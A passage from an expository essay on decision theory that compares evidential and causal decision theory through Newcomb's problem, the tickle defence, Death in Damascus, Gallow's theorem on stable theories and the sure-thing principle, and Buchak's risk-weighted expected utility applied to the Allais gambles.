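where the first sum runs over *K* and the second over *C*. The second set of probabilities describes what the act would bring about, and CDT keeps it. The first describes what the act merely indicates, and CDT replaces it with P(*K*). Gallow agrees with CDT that an act is not more worth choosing just because it indicates that things were already good. But he thinks CDT goes too far when it ignores everything that an act indicates. An act can also be evidence of how much good the agent is in a position to do, and in his view that evidence should count.

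EDT also violates the weak form of the principle, which covers only acts that lead to the same outcome whenever *E* is false. Suppose the clear box pays out only if the opaque box is full. Both acts pay nothing when the opaque box is empty, so under the weak form the agent may ignore that case. In the remaining case, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. But EDT still values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at only $200,200 (0.2 × $1,001,000). EDT is stable in Gallow's sense, so his theorem about stable theories also applies to it.

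In *The Sure Thing Principle*, Jeffrey (1982) surveyed about thirty years of argument over the principle, along with dominance and the strong independence axiom, which concerns preferences between gambles. He argued that all three are acceptable if and only if they are suitably qualified. For the sure-thing principle, the qualification was his condition of probabilistic independence. When that condition holds, the second term above is zero, and EDT agrees with the case-by-case comparison. The condition fails in both the mayoral election and Newcomb's problem, so Jeffrey's version of the principle applies to neither. The causal version excludes only the election.

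Pearl thinks that Jeffrey chose the wrong condition because he wanted to work with probability theory alone, which cannot distinguish causing something from being a sign of it. Pearl's complaint that the condition excludes too much is less convincing for one person's decision. Severity and treatment are correlated in the records behind the drug table, but the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory are the agent's own degrees of belief. A new patient may know that the others chose the drug because they felt only mildly ill, but have no such feeling to go on himself. He then need not treat his own choice as a sign that his illness is mild, so his degrees of belief can meet Jeffrey's condition even though the records do not.

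### Paying not to look

Now suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. Once it knows what is there, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever it sees. The agent can therefore predict that it will take both if it looks. If the predictor is as accurate about agents who look as about everyone else, an agent who looks has an 80 per cent chance of finding the box empty, and looking is worth $201,000. Leaving the box closed and taking it alone is worth $800,000, so an agent who follows EDT would pay up to $599,000 not to look.

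*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which a demon threatens to reveal the contents of the boxes unless the agent pays £100,000. The predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, so taking one box is worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £51,000. According to EDT, the agent should pay the demon, and would pay as much as £899,000, the difference between these values.

These prices depend heavily on the predictor's assumed accuracy. Let *r* be the probability that the box is full given that the agent looks. Looking is then worth *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is less than $800,000 only if *r* is below 0.799. Suppose the predictor tried to foresee only what each person would do without looking, and the agent is confident of taking one box in that case. Then *r* might be 0.8, and looking would be worth $801,000. EDT would recommend looking, and the agent would pay up to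 $1,000 to do so.

Paying to avoid information conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarise it as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. They explain the proof by comparing observations to American states and acts to tax regimes. A government that picks the best regime for each state will raise at least as much income overall as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country. Similarly, an agent who picks the best act for each possible observation does at least as well on average as one who picks a single act in advance. The proof assumes that each observation has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. This assumption fails for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, because the agent regards looking as a sign of an empty box.

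An evidentialist can reply that declining to look is reasonable when looking is itself bad news. Ahmed and Salow do show that refusing free information can be rational. They describe a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance reveals the hand's position only to within one place on either side. For 60 cents, someone can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the bet on even looks worth 67 cents, and she buys it and loses. She can foresee that a glance would lead her to the losing bet at every position, so she should decide not to look.

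The clock example supports the evidentialist less than it seems to. A person who looks at the clock does worse wherever the hand is pointing, so reasoning by cases is enough to show that she shouldn't look. In Newcomb's problem, reasoning by cases favors looking. It ranks an agent who looks for free and takes both boxes above one who pays $500,000 to keep the box closed and then takes it alone.

| Act | The box is full | The box is empty |
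|---|---|---|
| Pay, then take one box | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Looking is better by $501,000 in each column. The evidentialist has to answer that the full box is more likely for an agent who pays, which is the same weighting that led the EDT agent to take one box in the original problem. This reply is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to accept that weighting. In the original problem, an EDT agent gets $1,000 less than it could have in each case, while here the loss can reach nearly $600,000. Some betting arguments against EDT try to turn payments like this into a guaranteed loss.

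Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle in place of Good's, one that EDT can satisfy. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can still choose the same act for every answer, so it can only gain options. For example, suppose the agent can program a machine to look in the box and then choose for it, and the predictor foresees the program as accurately as it foresees a choice. The agent loses nothing by using the machine, because it can program it to take one box whatever the machine finds. Looking without the machine is bad news for an EDT agent because the agent would then take both boxes.

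### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists deny that their theory recommends taking one box. Their argument is easiest to follow in a medical case. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who believes this. She values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10, and she thinks her chance of cancer is 80 per cent given that she smokes and 20 per cent given that she does not. The evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × −9 + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the value of not smoking is 0.2 × −10 = −2. Under EDT she should stop, although she is certain that stopping will not protect her.

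The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that the gene could affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let *T* be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let *C* be the presence of the gene. Eells assumes that

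P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not-*C*)

An agent who is certain of *T* can drop it from both sides, so her act is equally probable with or without the gene. Independence is symmetric, so the gene is also equally probable whether or not she does the act. For example, once the smoker notices her craving, she may put her chance of cancer at 80 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −7 and abstaining −8, so EDT and dominance both favour smoking.

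The tickle defence is named after a thought experiment in which an agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. Eells claims that a description of her beliefs and desires can always make her choice uninformative in the same way. Evidentialists like Arif Ahmed, who accept that taking one box is right, do not need this defence.

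Gallow agrees that such self-knowledge sometimes removes the correlation but doubts that it always does. People may not be able to discover their beliefs and desires by introspection. Even if they can, they may not know exactly how these will lead to a choice, and the predictor may know more about that than they do. Someone may also choose without deliberating. Gallow argues that EDT can still be used to judge whether that person's choice was rational, and since she has noticed nothing about herself, taking one box will count as rational under EDT. This last objection does not affect evidentialists who offer EDT only as a guide to deliberation.

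Jeffrey used self-knowledge differently, without relying on a common cause. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) explains that he added the idea of ratifiability to the second edition of his book. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still think it best assuming she had made a final decision to do it. The next table assumes that the prediction depends on her decision and that she could still change her act at the last moment.

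| Final act | She decided on one box | She decided on both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $801,000 | $201,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. This result holds because her decision, which the predictor foresaw, provides all the evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor can also foresee last-minute changes of mind, taking both boxes after deciding on one is still a sign that the box is empty, and the columns no longer have these values.

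### Deliberation and its limits

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in much detail how an agent acquires the self-knowledge she needs. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher value, and then recalculates the values. According to Khan, this process does not lead an evidentialist to take both boxes. If she starts undecided, she ends up likely to take one box, with some chance of taking both. Eells then added an urge to reach a decision, but such an urge has little to do with which act the agent prefers.

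Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a better account of deliberation makes the tickle defence work in more cases, though not in all. As Khan describes Huttegger's model, the agent still moves towards the act with the higher value, while the probability of a full box given one act moves closer to its probability given the other as she learns more about her own motives.

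In our example, the two probabilities start at 0.8 and 0.2, and EDT favours one box until the gap between them falls below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. The extra $1,000 then outweighs the remaining evidence, and the agent begins to move towards taking both boxes. When the gap reaches zero, EDT and CDT use the same weights, so she takes both with certainty. She also has no reason to pay to keep the box closed, because she would take both whether she looked or not.

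The figure of 0.001 makes the defence fragile. If an agent's self-knowledge removes 99 per cent of the original gap of 0.6, the remaining 0.006 still makes one box better by $5,000. Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove the correlation completely, for example if the agent believes the predictor understands her decisions better than she does. With prizes of this size, even a slight suspicion of this is enough for EDT to recommend one box.

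Khan uses a problem called Death in Damascus to ask what happens when deliberation does remove the whole correlation but neither act dominates. Death has predicted where Tereza will be tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| Act | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
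| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and *y* the same probability given that she flees. The evidential value of staying is 10*x*, and the value of fleeing is 9 − 10*y*. The two are equal when *x* + *y* = 0.9. EDT recommends staying if the sum is higher and fleeing if it is lower. If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99. The sum is 1, so EDT recommends staying, which spares her the journey.

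The agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Deliberation shrinks that difference to zero, so the difference must eventually pass the point at which she changes her mind. Tereza's choice in Death in Damascus depends instead on the sum of the two probabilities, which isn't fixed by making them equal. Khan considers it most plausible that the two probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts. Both would then end at 0.5, the sum would still be 1, and Tereza would stay. If only *y* moved, falling to 0.01, the sum would be 0.02 and she would flee. If only *x* moved, rising to 0.99, she would stay. Khan doubts that moving only one of them would be rational, since both reflect the same fact about how reliable Death is.

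Some causal decision theorists think Tereza should use a random device that makes her flee slightly less than half the time. Khan shows that Huttegger's evidentialist reaches this answer only under very special conditions. If the probabilities move by equal amounts, she must start with a sum of exactly 0.9 and already have the right chance of fleeing, so deliberation contributes nothing. On other paths, the two processes must run at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that the tickle defence has not reconciled EDT with CDT in problems like this one.

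No act dominates in Death in Damascus, so the result is consistent with the agreement between EDT and dominance. A defender of the tickle defense could also question Khan's comparison. Once Tereza's choice gives her no evidence about where Death is, a causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would recommend the same act. The advice to use a random device is for someone who still treats her choice as evidence. But this reply leaves open which beliefs Tereza should end up with. Whether she stays or flees can depend on how the correlation disappeared, and EDT has no rule for choosing between the ways it could disappear.

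## Stable decision theories and why they break the sure-thing principle

Death in Damascus is awkward for CDT as well. Neither act dominates, so to apply CDT Tereza needs a probability for where Death is, and that probability depends on where she expects to go. Gallow illustrates the difficulty with a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire that will destroy it. The traveller can stop only one general, and she does not know which has the orders. But her history books record that the library burned, and nobody can change the past, so she knows she will stop the wrong one.

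Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that she will stop the general on the left. She should then be 90 per cent sure that the general on the right has the orders, so CDT recommends stopping him instead. If this advice makes her 90 per cent sure that she will stop the general on the right, she should think that the general on the left probably has the orders, and CDT recommends stopping him. CDT always recommends against the choice she currently expects to make.

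Gallow calls a choice between two acts self-frustrating if the agent knows that, whichever she chooses, the other would have made things better, and self-reinforcing if she knows that, whichever she chooses, the other would have made things worse. His example of a self-reinforcing decision is someone who must choose which of two embryos will develop into a person, and who thinks that only the well-being of actual people matters. The embryo she picks will become a person with a life worth living, and the interests of the other will not count. According to CDT, if she expects to pick the embryo on the right, picking the one on the left is irrational, but it becomes rational as she picks it.

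An agent can face the same problem without being certain of failure. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, Death tends to guess Damascus. He correctly predicts 90 per cent of those who go to Damascus but only 60 per cent of those who go to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the journey costs nothing. If *a* is the agent's probability that she will go to Aleppo, the causal values are

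*U*(Aleppo) = 9 − 5*a*

*U*(Damascus) = 1 + 5*a*

CDT favours Aleppo by 6.5 to 3.5 when *a* is 0.5, but Damascus by 5.5 to 4.5 when *a* is 0.9. So according to CDT, an agent who is nearly sure she is going to Aleppo should switch to Damascus, even though 40 per cent of people who go to Aleppo survive and only 10 per cent of those who go to Damascus do.

Many philosophers dislike this instability because they think that if an act is rational, anyone who chooses it should have chosen rationally. Under CDT, the time traveller may stop the general on the left only while she thinks she probably won't, so once she decides to do it, it is no longer permissible.

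She could toss a coin to decide. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that an even chance of each act is ratifiable in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, although neither act is by itself. But Death might be able to tell when someone is randomising and hunt them down wherever they are. Armendt also warns against solving a decision problem by adding an option to it.

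### Ranking acts without predicting oneself

Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can rank the acts using only the value of each act in each case and the probability of each case given each act. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two acts, either one is more rational or they tie. It must also be transitive, so if *A* is at least as rational as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as rational as *C*. The agent's probabilities for her own acts, which Gallow calls act probabilities, cannot affect the ranking. EDT and several revisions of CDT, including Gallow's own, are stable.

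He illustrates stability with a simple equilibrium theory. Probabilities for the agent's acts are in equilibrium if, calculated with those probabilities, every act with positive probability has the same causal value and no other act has a higher one. On this theory, an act is rational if at least one equilibrium gives it a positive probability. For the time traveller, the only equilibrium is 50 per cent for each general, so she may stop either. The embryo decision has three equilibria: certainty of picking the left, certainty of picking the right, and an even split. The theory is stable because the equilibria don't depend on what the agent actually expects to do.

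Gallow offers this theory only as an illustration, and it has an unattractive consequence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, following an objection by Brian Skyrms to ratifiability, describes a self-frustrating choice between two boxes and adds the option of opening neither. Opening neither pays 1 cent, and if the predictor foresaw it, both boxes are empty. An agent who is sure she will open neither has nothing to gain by changing her mind. Opening neither is therefore an equilibrium, and the theory counts it as rational, even though she could be sure of at least a dollar by opening a box.

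*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) shows with a self-reinforcing example that other revisions of CDT conflict. In the example, a very accurate predictor has guessed whether the agent will choose Up or Down.

| Act | Predicted: Up | Predicted: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would compare only 34 and 44, as EDT does, and choose Down. Gallow, Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare the row totals, 74 and 66, and choose Up. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act. James Joyce's answer depends on which act the agent thought more likely when she began deliberating, so his theory is not stable in Gallow's sense. All of these philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

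### What the theorem assumes

In a paper accepted by the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Gallow proves that, given two assumptions, none of these theories can combine stability with CDT's way of reasoning by cases. His proof concerns his strong form of the causal sure-thing principle, which lets the agent ignore a case in which two acts are equally rational. The weak form lets her do so only if the two acts always have the same outcome in that case.

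Under one assumption, Avoid Universal Uniform Domination, an act in a problem with finitely many cases is irrational if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of every other act. This assumption is much weaker than ordinary dominance. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box might bring $1,000,000 and taking both might bring only $1,000, so the assumption does not rule out taking one box, and an evidentialist can accept it.

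The other assumption, Risk Neutrality, applies to an agent who values a 50 per cent chance of $100 exactly as much as $50 for certain. For such an agent, replacing uncertain sums with their averages should make no difference. Suppose that an infallible predictor offers two envelopes labelled "both" and "one", and fills them with the average payoffs from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 80 per cent accurate. If the predictor foresees that the agent will pick "both", that envelope contains $201,000 and the "one" envelope contains $200,000. If it foresees "one", the "both" envelope contains $801,000 and the "one" envelope contains $800,000. Under Risk Neutrality, a stable theory must rank the envelopes in the same order as the original acts.

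Under this assumption, a stable theory for a risk-neutral agent can use only the average value of each act given each choice the agent might make, so it must give the same answer to any two problems with the same averages. The assumption does not imply that risk aversion is irrational.

### Two games with the same averages

Gallow's proof uses matrices and a small probability, δ, but two games with δ set at 0.2 are enough to show how it works. In both, a host has $100 to put in two closed boxes, A and B. The agent may take one box. The host's predictions are always correct.

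In the wheel game, the host first spins a wheel. There is a 20 per cent chance that the spin assigns the money to box A, whatever the agent is going to do. Otherwise the host predicts which box the agent will take and puts the money in the other one.

| Act | The wheel awards the money to A | No award, predicted A | No award, predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Take B | $0 | $100 | $0 |

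If the wheel awards the money to A, taking A pays $100 and taking B pays nothing, so A is more rational by the assumption about hopeless acts. If the wheel makes no award, whichever box the agent takes will be empty and the other will hold $100. Swapping the labels A and B would not change this problem. A stable theory has no other information to distinguish the boxes, and its ranking must be complete, so it ranks the boxes equally. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can then ignore the possibility of no award, and A is more rational overall.

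The split game has no wheel. If the host foresees that the agent will take B, all the money goes into A. If the host foresees that she will take A, there is a 60 per cent chance that all the money goes into B and a 40 per cent chance that $50 goes into each box. The averages for the two games are identical.

| Box | Average contents if the agent takes A | Average contents if the agent takes B |
|---|---|---|
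| A | $20 | $100 |
| B | $80 | $0 |

For example, if the agent takes box A in the wheel game, the box contains $100 with probability 0.2, which averages $20. If she takes A in the split game, it contains $50 with probability 0.4, which also averages $20. A stable theory must rank the boxes in the same order in both games, so taking A must be more rational in the split game too.

But the agent's choice does not cause the split, and both boxes pay $50 if there is one, so the weak sure-thing principle allows her to ignore that case. In the remaining problem, the box she takes is empty and the other holds $100. This problem is symmetric, so the boxes must tie, which contradicts ranking A above B, as Gallow's argument requires.

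He describes the move between problems as rescaling a column of the averages. In the wheel game, the averages given that the agent takes A are 20 and 80. Subtracting 20 from each and multiplying by 5/3 gives 0 and 100, the figures for the symmetric problem. He generalises an argument from an unpublished manuscript by Weatherson to prove that anyone who accepts the weak principle and Risk Neutrality must allow this operation on any column. The proof works by adding or removing a case, like the split, in which all the acts have the same outcome. With payoffs of 0 and 1, he subtracts δ from each entry and divides by 1 − 2δ, which requires δ to be below 1/2. At 1/2 the two entries would be equal, and no rescaling could separate them.

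Stable theories break the principle at different points in this argument. EDT and Gallow's theory both favour A in both games, and both break the principle in the split game. EDT favours A because $20 is better than nothing, and in the split game that preference depends entirely on the fact that taking A is a sign of a split. Gallow's theory favours A because the totals are 120 and 80. The equilibrium theory breaks the strong principle in the wheel game. Its only equilibrium is a 62.5 per cent chance of taking A, so taking either box is rational, even though the chance of an award to A should have broken the tie.

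Orthodox CDT avoids the contradiction because it uses the act probabilities. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to take either box, A is worth $60 and B $40 in both games. In the wheel game, the boxes tie if the wheel makes no award. In the split game, however, a split happens only when she is going to take A, so if she supposes that there is no split, she must lower her probability of taking A from 50 to 37.5 per cent. This makes the money more likely to be in A, so A is worth $62.50 and B $37.50, and there is no tie to carry over. A stable theory cannot use this change in her expectations.

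### The weak principle and Three Doors

Gallow's other proposition shows that a stable theory cannot keep even the weak principle by itself. He again assumes Risk Neutrality, but replaces the assumption about hopeless acts with a slightly stronger one: an act is rational only if it would still be rational after a hopeless act was removed from the available options.

Suppose that $60 is in one of three boxes, and the agent's choice is evidence about which.

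| Location of the money | If she takes A | If she takes B | If she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Moving every label along by one place leaves the problem unchanged, so all three boxes tie. If the money is in C, A and B both pay nothing. By the weak principle, A and B must still tie on the supposition that the money is not in C. C is then certain to be empty, and the averages for the other boxes are as follows.

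| Box | If she takes A | If she takes B | If she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $24 | $20 | $45 |
| B | $36 | $40 | $15 |

Risk Neutrality lets the agent treat these averages as definite sums. Box C pays nothing in every case, which is less than any amount the other boxes could pay, so she can rule it out. This also removes the last column, because an infallible predictor would not have predicted a choice she cannot make. A now pays $24 or $20, while B pays $36 or $40, so B must be better, although the weak principle required a tie.

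Orthodox CDT avoids this result by violating the assumption about crossing off hopeless acts. Gallow shows this with the Three Doors problem. Door X costs the agent $100, and door P pays her $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw that she would choose X, and nothing otherwise. She currently thinks she will very probably choose X.

CDT then recommends Q, because she thinks the $101 is probably there. If X were removed, she would be certain that Q was empty, and CDT would recommend P. So a door that she should obviously leave alone changes which of the other doors CDT recommends. Those who want stability think she should rule out X, notice that Q pays nothing unless she chooses X, and take P.

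This recommendation is strange, but it arises only when the agent is in a strange state of mind. Q has the higher causal value only if she is more than 100/101 (about 99 per cent) sure that she will choose X. She must therefore be almost certain that she will lose $100 when she could gain $100. If she noticed that X was a bad choice and became even slightly less sure of making it, CDT would recommend P.

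### Accepting instability

Armendt, who wrote before Gallow's theorem, denies that instability is a problem for CDT. He defends the theory against Andy Egan's example, in which Mary is considering shooting her rival. Shooting and hitting him is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks she would hit him, but she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Egan objects that CDT recommends shooting even though this is irrational, because Mary should expect to miss if she shoots.

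Armendt replies that Egan applies a recommendation after the beliefs behind it have changed. Shooting looks best to Mary while she thinks she has no lesion. Once she sees that she is inclined to shoot, she has evidence of a lesion, and CDT recommends not shooting. CDT's advice always depends on her current beliefs, and a rational choice should use all of them.

Advice can still become stable if the agent keeps deliberating. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, favours the gradual process that Skyrms modelled, in which the agent deliberates until her probabilities stop changing. In the wheel game, she ends with a 62.5 per cent chance of taking A, and each box is then worth $50. Mary stops when she thinks she is equally likely to hit or miss.

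How far the sure-thing principle holds depends on what "rational given *E*" means. Suppose the agent has reached 62.5 per cent in the wheel game and keeps that figure while she considers the two possibilities. A is better by $100 if the wheel makes an award, and B is better by $25 if it does not. Weighted at 20 and 80 per cent, these differences cancel out, and the overall tie is consistent with the principle. But if she deliberates again, supposing there is no award, she ends at 50 per cent and the boxes tie. The principle then requires her to prefer A overall, but deliberating about the whole game leaves her indifferent.

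Skyrms's and Joyce's theories depend on the agent's starting point, so they are not stable in Gallow's sense. Gallow notes that they still violate the sure-thing principle. Accepting instability is therefore not enough to save the principle. To save it, the agent must also judge the acts in every case using a single set of beliefs about what she will do, even when a little more deliberation would have changed those beliefs.

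Deliberation may also never settle. Schwarz imagines that Death's sister will kill the agent if she ends up unsure where to go. Death himself predicts her destination correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so it seems better to pick either city than to remain undecided. But neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz is unsure whether every option is irrational or decision theory yields no advice in this case.

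### Doing without a complete ranking

The proof for the wheel game relies on a tie between the boxes when there is no award. Someone might accept that neither box is the more rational choice but deny that they tie. Spencer and Fusco's view of Weatherson's table suggests how. They permit both Up and Down because each would be better than the other if the agent chose it. This remains true if we add 1 to both of Up's payoffs, so both acts remain permissible. If the acts had been tied, the extra 1 would have made Up better, so it is more natural to treat them as incomparable. The proof can also be run on a self-reinforcing version of the game, where the host puts the money in the box that the agent will take unless the wheel awards it to A. But if the boxes are incomparable when there is no award, the sure-thing principle does not apply.

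Gallow anticipates this in a footnote, where he suggests reading "at least as rational as" to mean "not less rational than". He takes this to give a complete and transitive ranking even when some acts are incomparable. The relation is complete, but it need not be transitive. Suppose an agent cannot compare a career in law with one in medicine, even if the law career pays an extra dollar. Then law is not less rational than medicine, and medicine is not less rational than law with the extra dollar. But law is less rational than law with the extra dollar.

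The wheel game involves only two acts, so the proof doesn't need transitivity, but it does need the sure-thing principle to hold under the new reading. Under that reading, if the agent can't rank the two careers given not-*E*, and law pays one dollar more given *E*, she has to choose law, however unlikely *E* is. Anyone who thinks some options are incomparable has good reason to reject that version of the principle.

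The three-box argument is harder to escape this way. Suppose a theory counts an act as rational whenever no other act is more rational. If the three boxes are incomparable, the weak principle implies that neither A nor B is more rational than the other when the money is not in C, so both are rational. A should then remain rational after the agent removes C from the options. But A then pays $24 or $20 and B pays at least $36, so A is not rational. An incomplete ranking can therefore avoid the conflict with the strong principle, but it cannot combine the weak principle with Gallow's other assumptions.

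### Rejecting an assumption

The assumption about hopeless acts is very hard to reject, because in the wheel game it only requires the agent to prefer a box that certainly contains $100 to one that is certainly empty.

Risk Neutrality looks easier to doubt, because some problems with unstable advice provoke risk-averse intuitions. Solomon discusses one by Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an envelope contains $40 and two boxes contain $100 between them. If the prediction was that the agent would take one of the boxes, the other contains the whole $100. If the prediction was that she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, but for a risk-neutral follower of CDT at least one box is always worth $50 or more. Solomon shows that CDT can recommend the envelope to someone who dislikes risk. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident that the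 predictor expected her to take the envelope and 25 per cent confident of each box. On one way of measuring risk aversion, each box is worth only $31.25 to her.

This may explain the intuition about the envelope, but it does not weaken the theorem. A general theory of rational choice must also cover risk-neutral agents, and one such agent is enough to produce the contradiction. A theory could avoid it only by giving even that agent different advice in the wheel and split games. CDT gives the same advice in both, because for any given act probabilities it assigns the boxes the same values. Those values also depend only on the averages. A stable theory that separated the games would draw a distinction that orthodox causal theorists do not recognise.

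The remaining option is to give up the sure-thing principle, as Gallow does. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that agents who violate the principle because of their attitude to risk can end up with a plan that is worse in every case than an available alternative. Stable theories violate the principle for a different reason, so whether they also lead to such plans needs separate examination. Gallow admits that his theory sometimes recommends a dominated act in unusual problems, though he thinks such acts can seem rational when one looks at the details.

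The split game gives his side a reason to resist even the weak principle. If the host splits the money, the choice between the boxes makes no difference, but taking A is evidence that the host has split it and taking B is evidence against this. An agent who takes A should expect that the other box would have paid $60 more on average, while an agent who takes B should expect to have missed out on $100. Leaving out the split makes these losses equal. Someone who thinks an act is better when it is evidence of a smaller loss will therefore think that an agent who leaves out the split ignores something that matters to her choice.

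## Risk-sensitive theories: cases that interact without a predictor

In the wheel and split games, the agent's choice was evidence about where the host had put the money. But many people violate the sure-thing principle even when nobody has predicted their choices. The best-known examples involve two pairs of gambles that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Savage presented them as a lottery in which one of 100 tickets is drawn at random.

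| Gamble | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–11 (10%) | Tickets 12–100 (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as Ahmed notes in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, a 2013 book by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Gamble 1 makes a person a millionaire for certain, so even a 1 per cent chance of losing that seems a bad risk. With gambles 3 and 4 the person will probably win nothing anyway, so giving up one chance in a hundred seems worthwhile for a prize five times as large.

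An agent who follows Savage's principle should ignore tickets 12–100, because the two gambles in each pair pay the same on those tickets. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Someone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, but most people don't.

Nor can expected utility theory explain the common preferences by saying that extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Let the utility of $0 be 0, and let *a* and *b* be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

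*a* > 0.1*b* + 0.89*a*, or 0.11*a* > 0.1*b*

and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires 0.1*b* > 0.11*a*. No values of *a* and *b* satisfy both.

Savage admitted that he had the common preferences himself at first, but after drawing up the table he decided that preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 had been a mistake. Briggs (2015), in another review of *Risk and Rationality*, lists two alternatives to calling the preferences irrational. One is to redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit expected utility theory. The other, which Buchak chooses, is to reject the theory.

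### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's replacement, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), adds a third attitude to the agent's utilities and probabilities. This is a risk function *r*, which determines how much the agent cares about what happens in the better cases compared with the worse ones. Order the possible outcomes of an act from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. The value of the act is then

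REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(P(at least *x*₂)) · [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(P(at least *x*ₙ)) · [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

The agent begins with the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is her chance of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) describes as a special case of the theory. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a bet on a fair coin that pays 100 units of utility or nothing is worth 25, because a chance of one half counts as one quarter. If *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*, the same bet is worth about 71, and the agent seeks risk.

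Buchak and Briggs discuss an imaginary agent called Rhoda whose risk function is *p*². Let her utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Like most people, Rhoda prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, each by 0.09 in expected utility.

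The reversal comes from ticket 1. Moving from gamble 1 to gamble 2 removes that ticket's $1 million prize, which lowers the value to Rhoda by 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. Moving from gamble 3 to gamble 4 removes the same prize but lowers the value by only 0.11² − 0.1², or 0.0021. Raising the prize on tickets 2–11 adds 0.01 in both pairs. The loss on ticket 1 is therefore larger than the gain on tickets 2–11 in the first pair and smaller in the second, although the pairs differ only in the prizes on the other 89 tickets.

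Rhoda still obeys dominance by cases. If one act has a better outcome than another in every column, it also gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of utility, and its REU is higher. She violates only the principle that part of a gamble can be judged separately from the rest.

### What the defence claims

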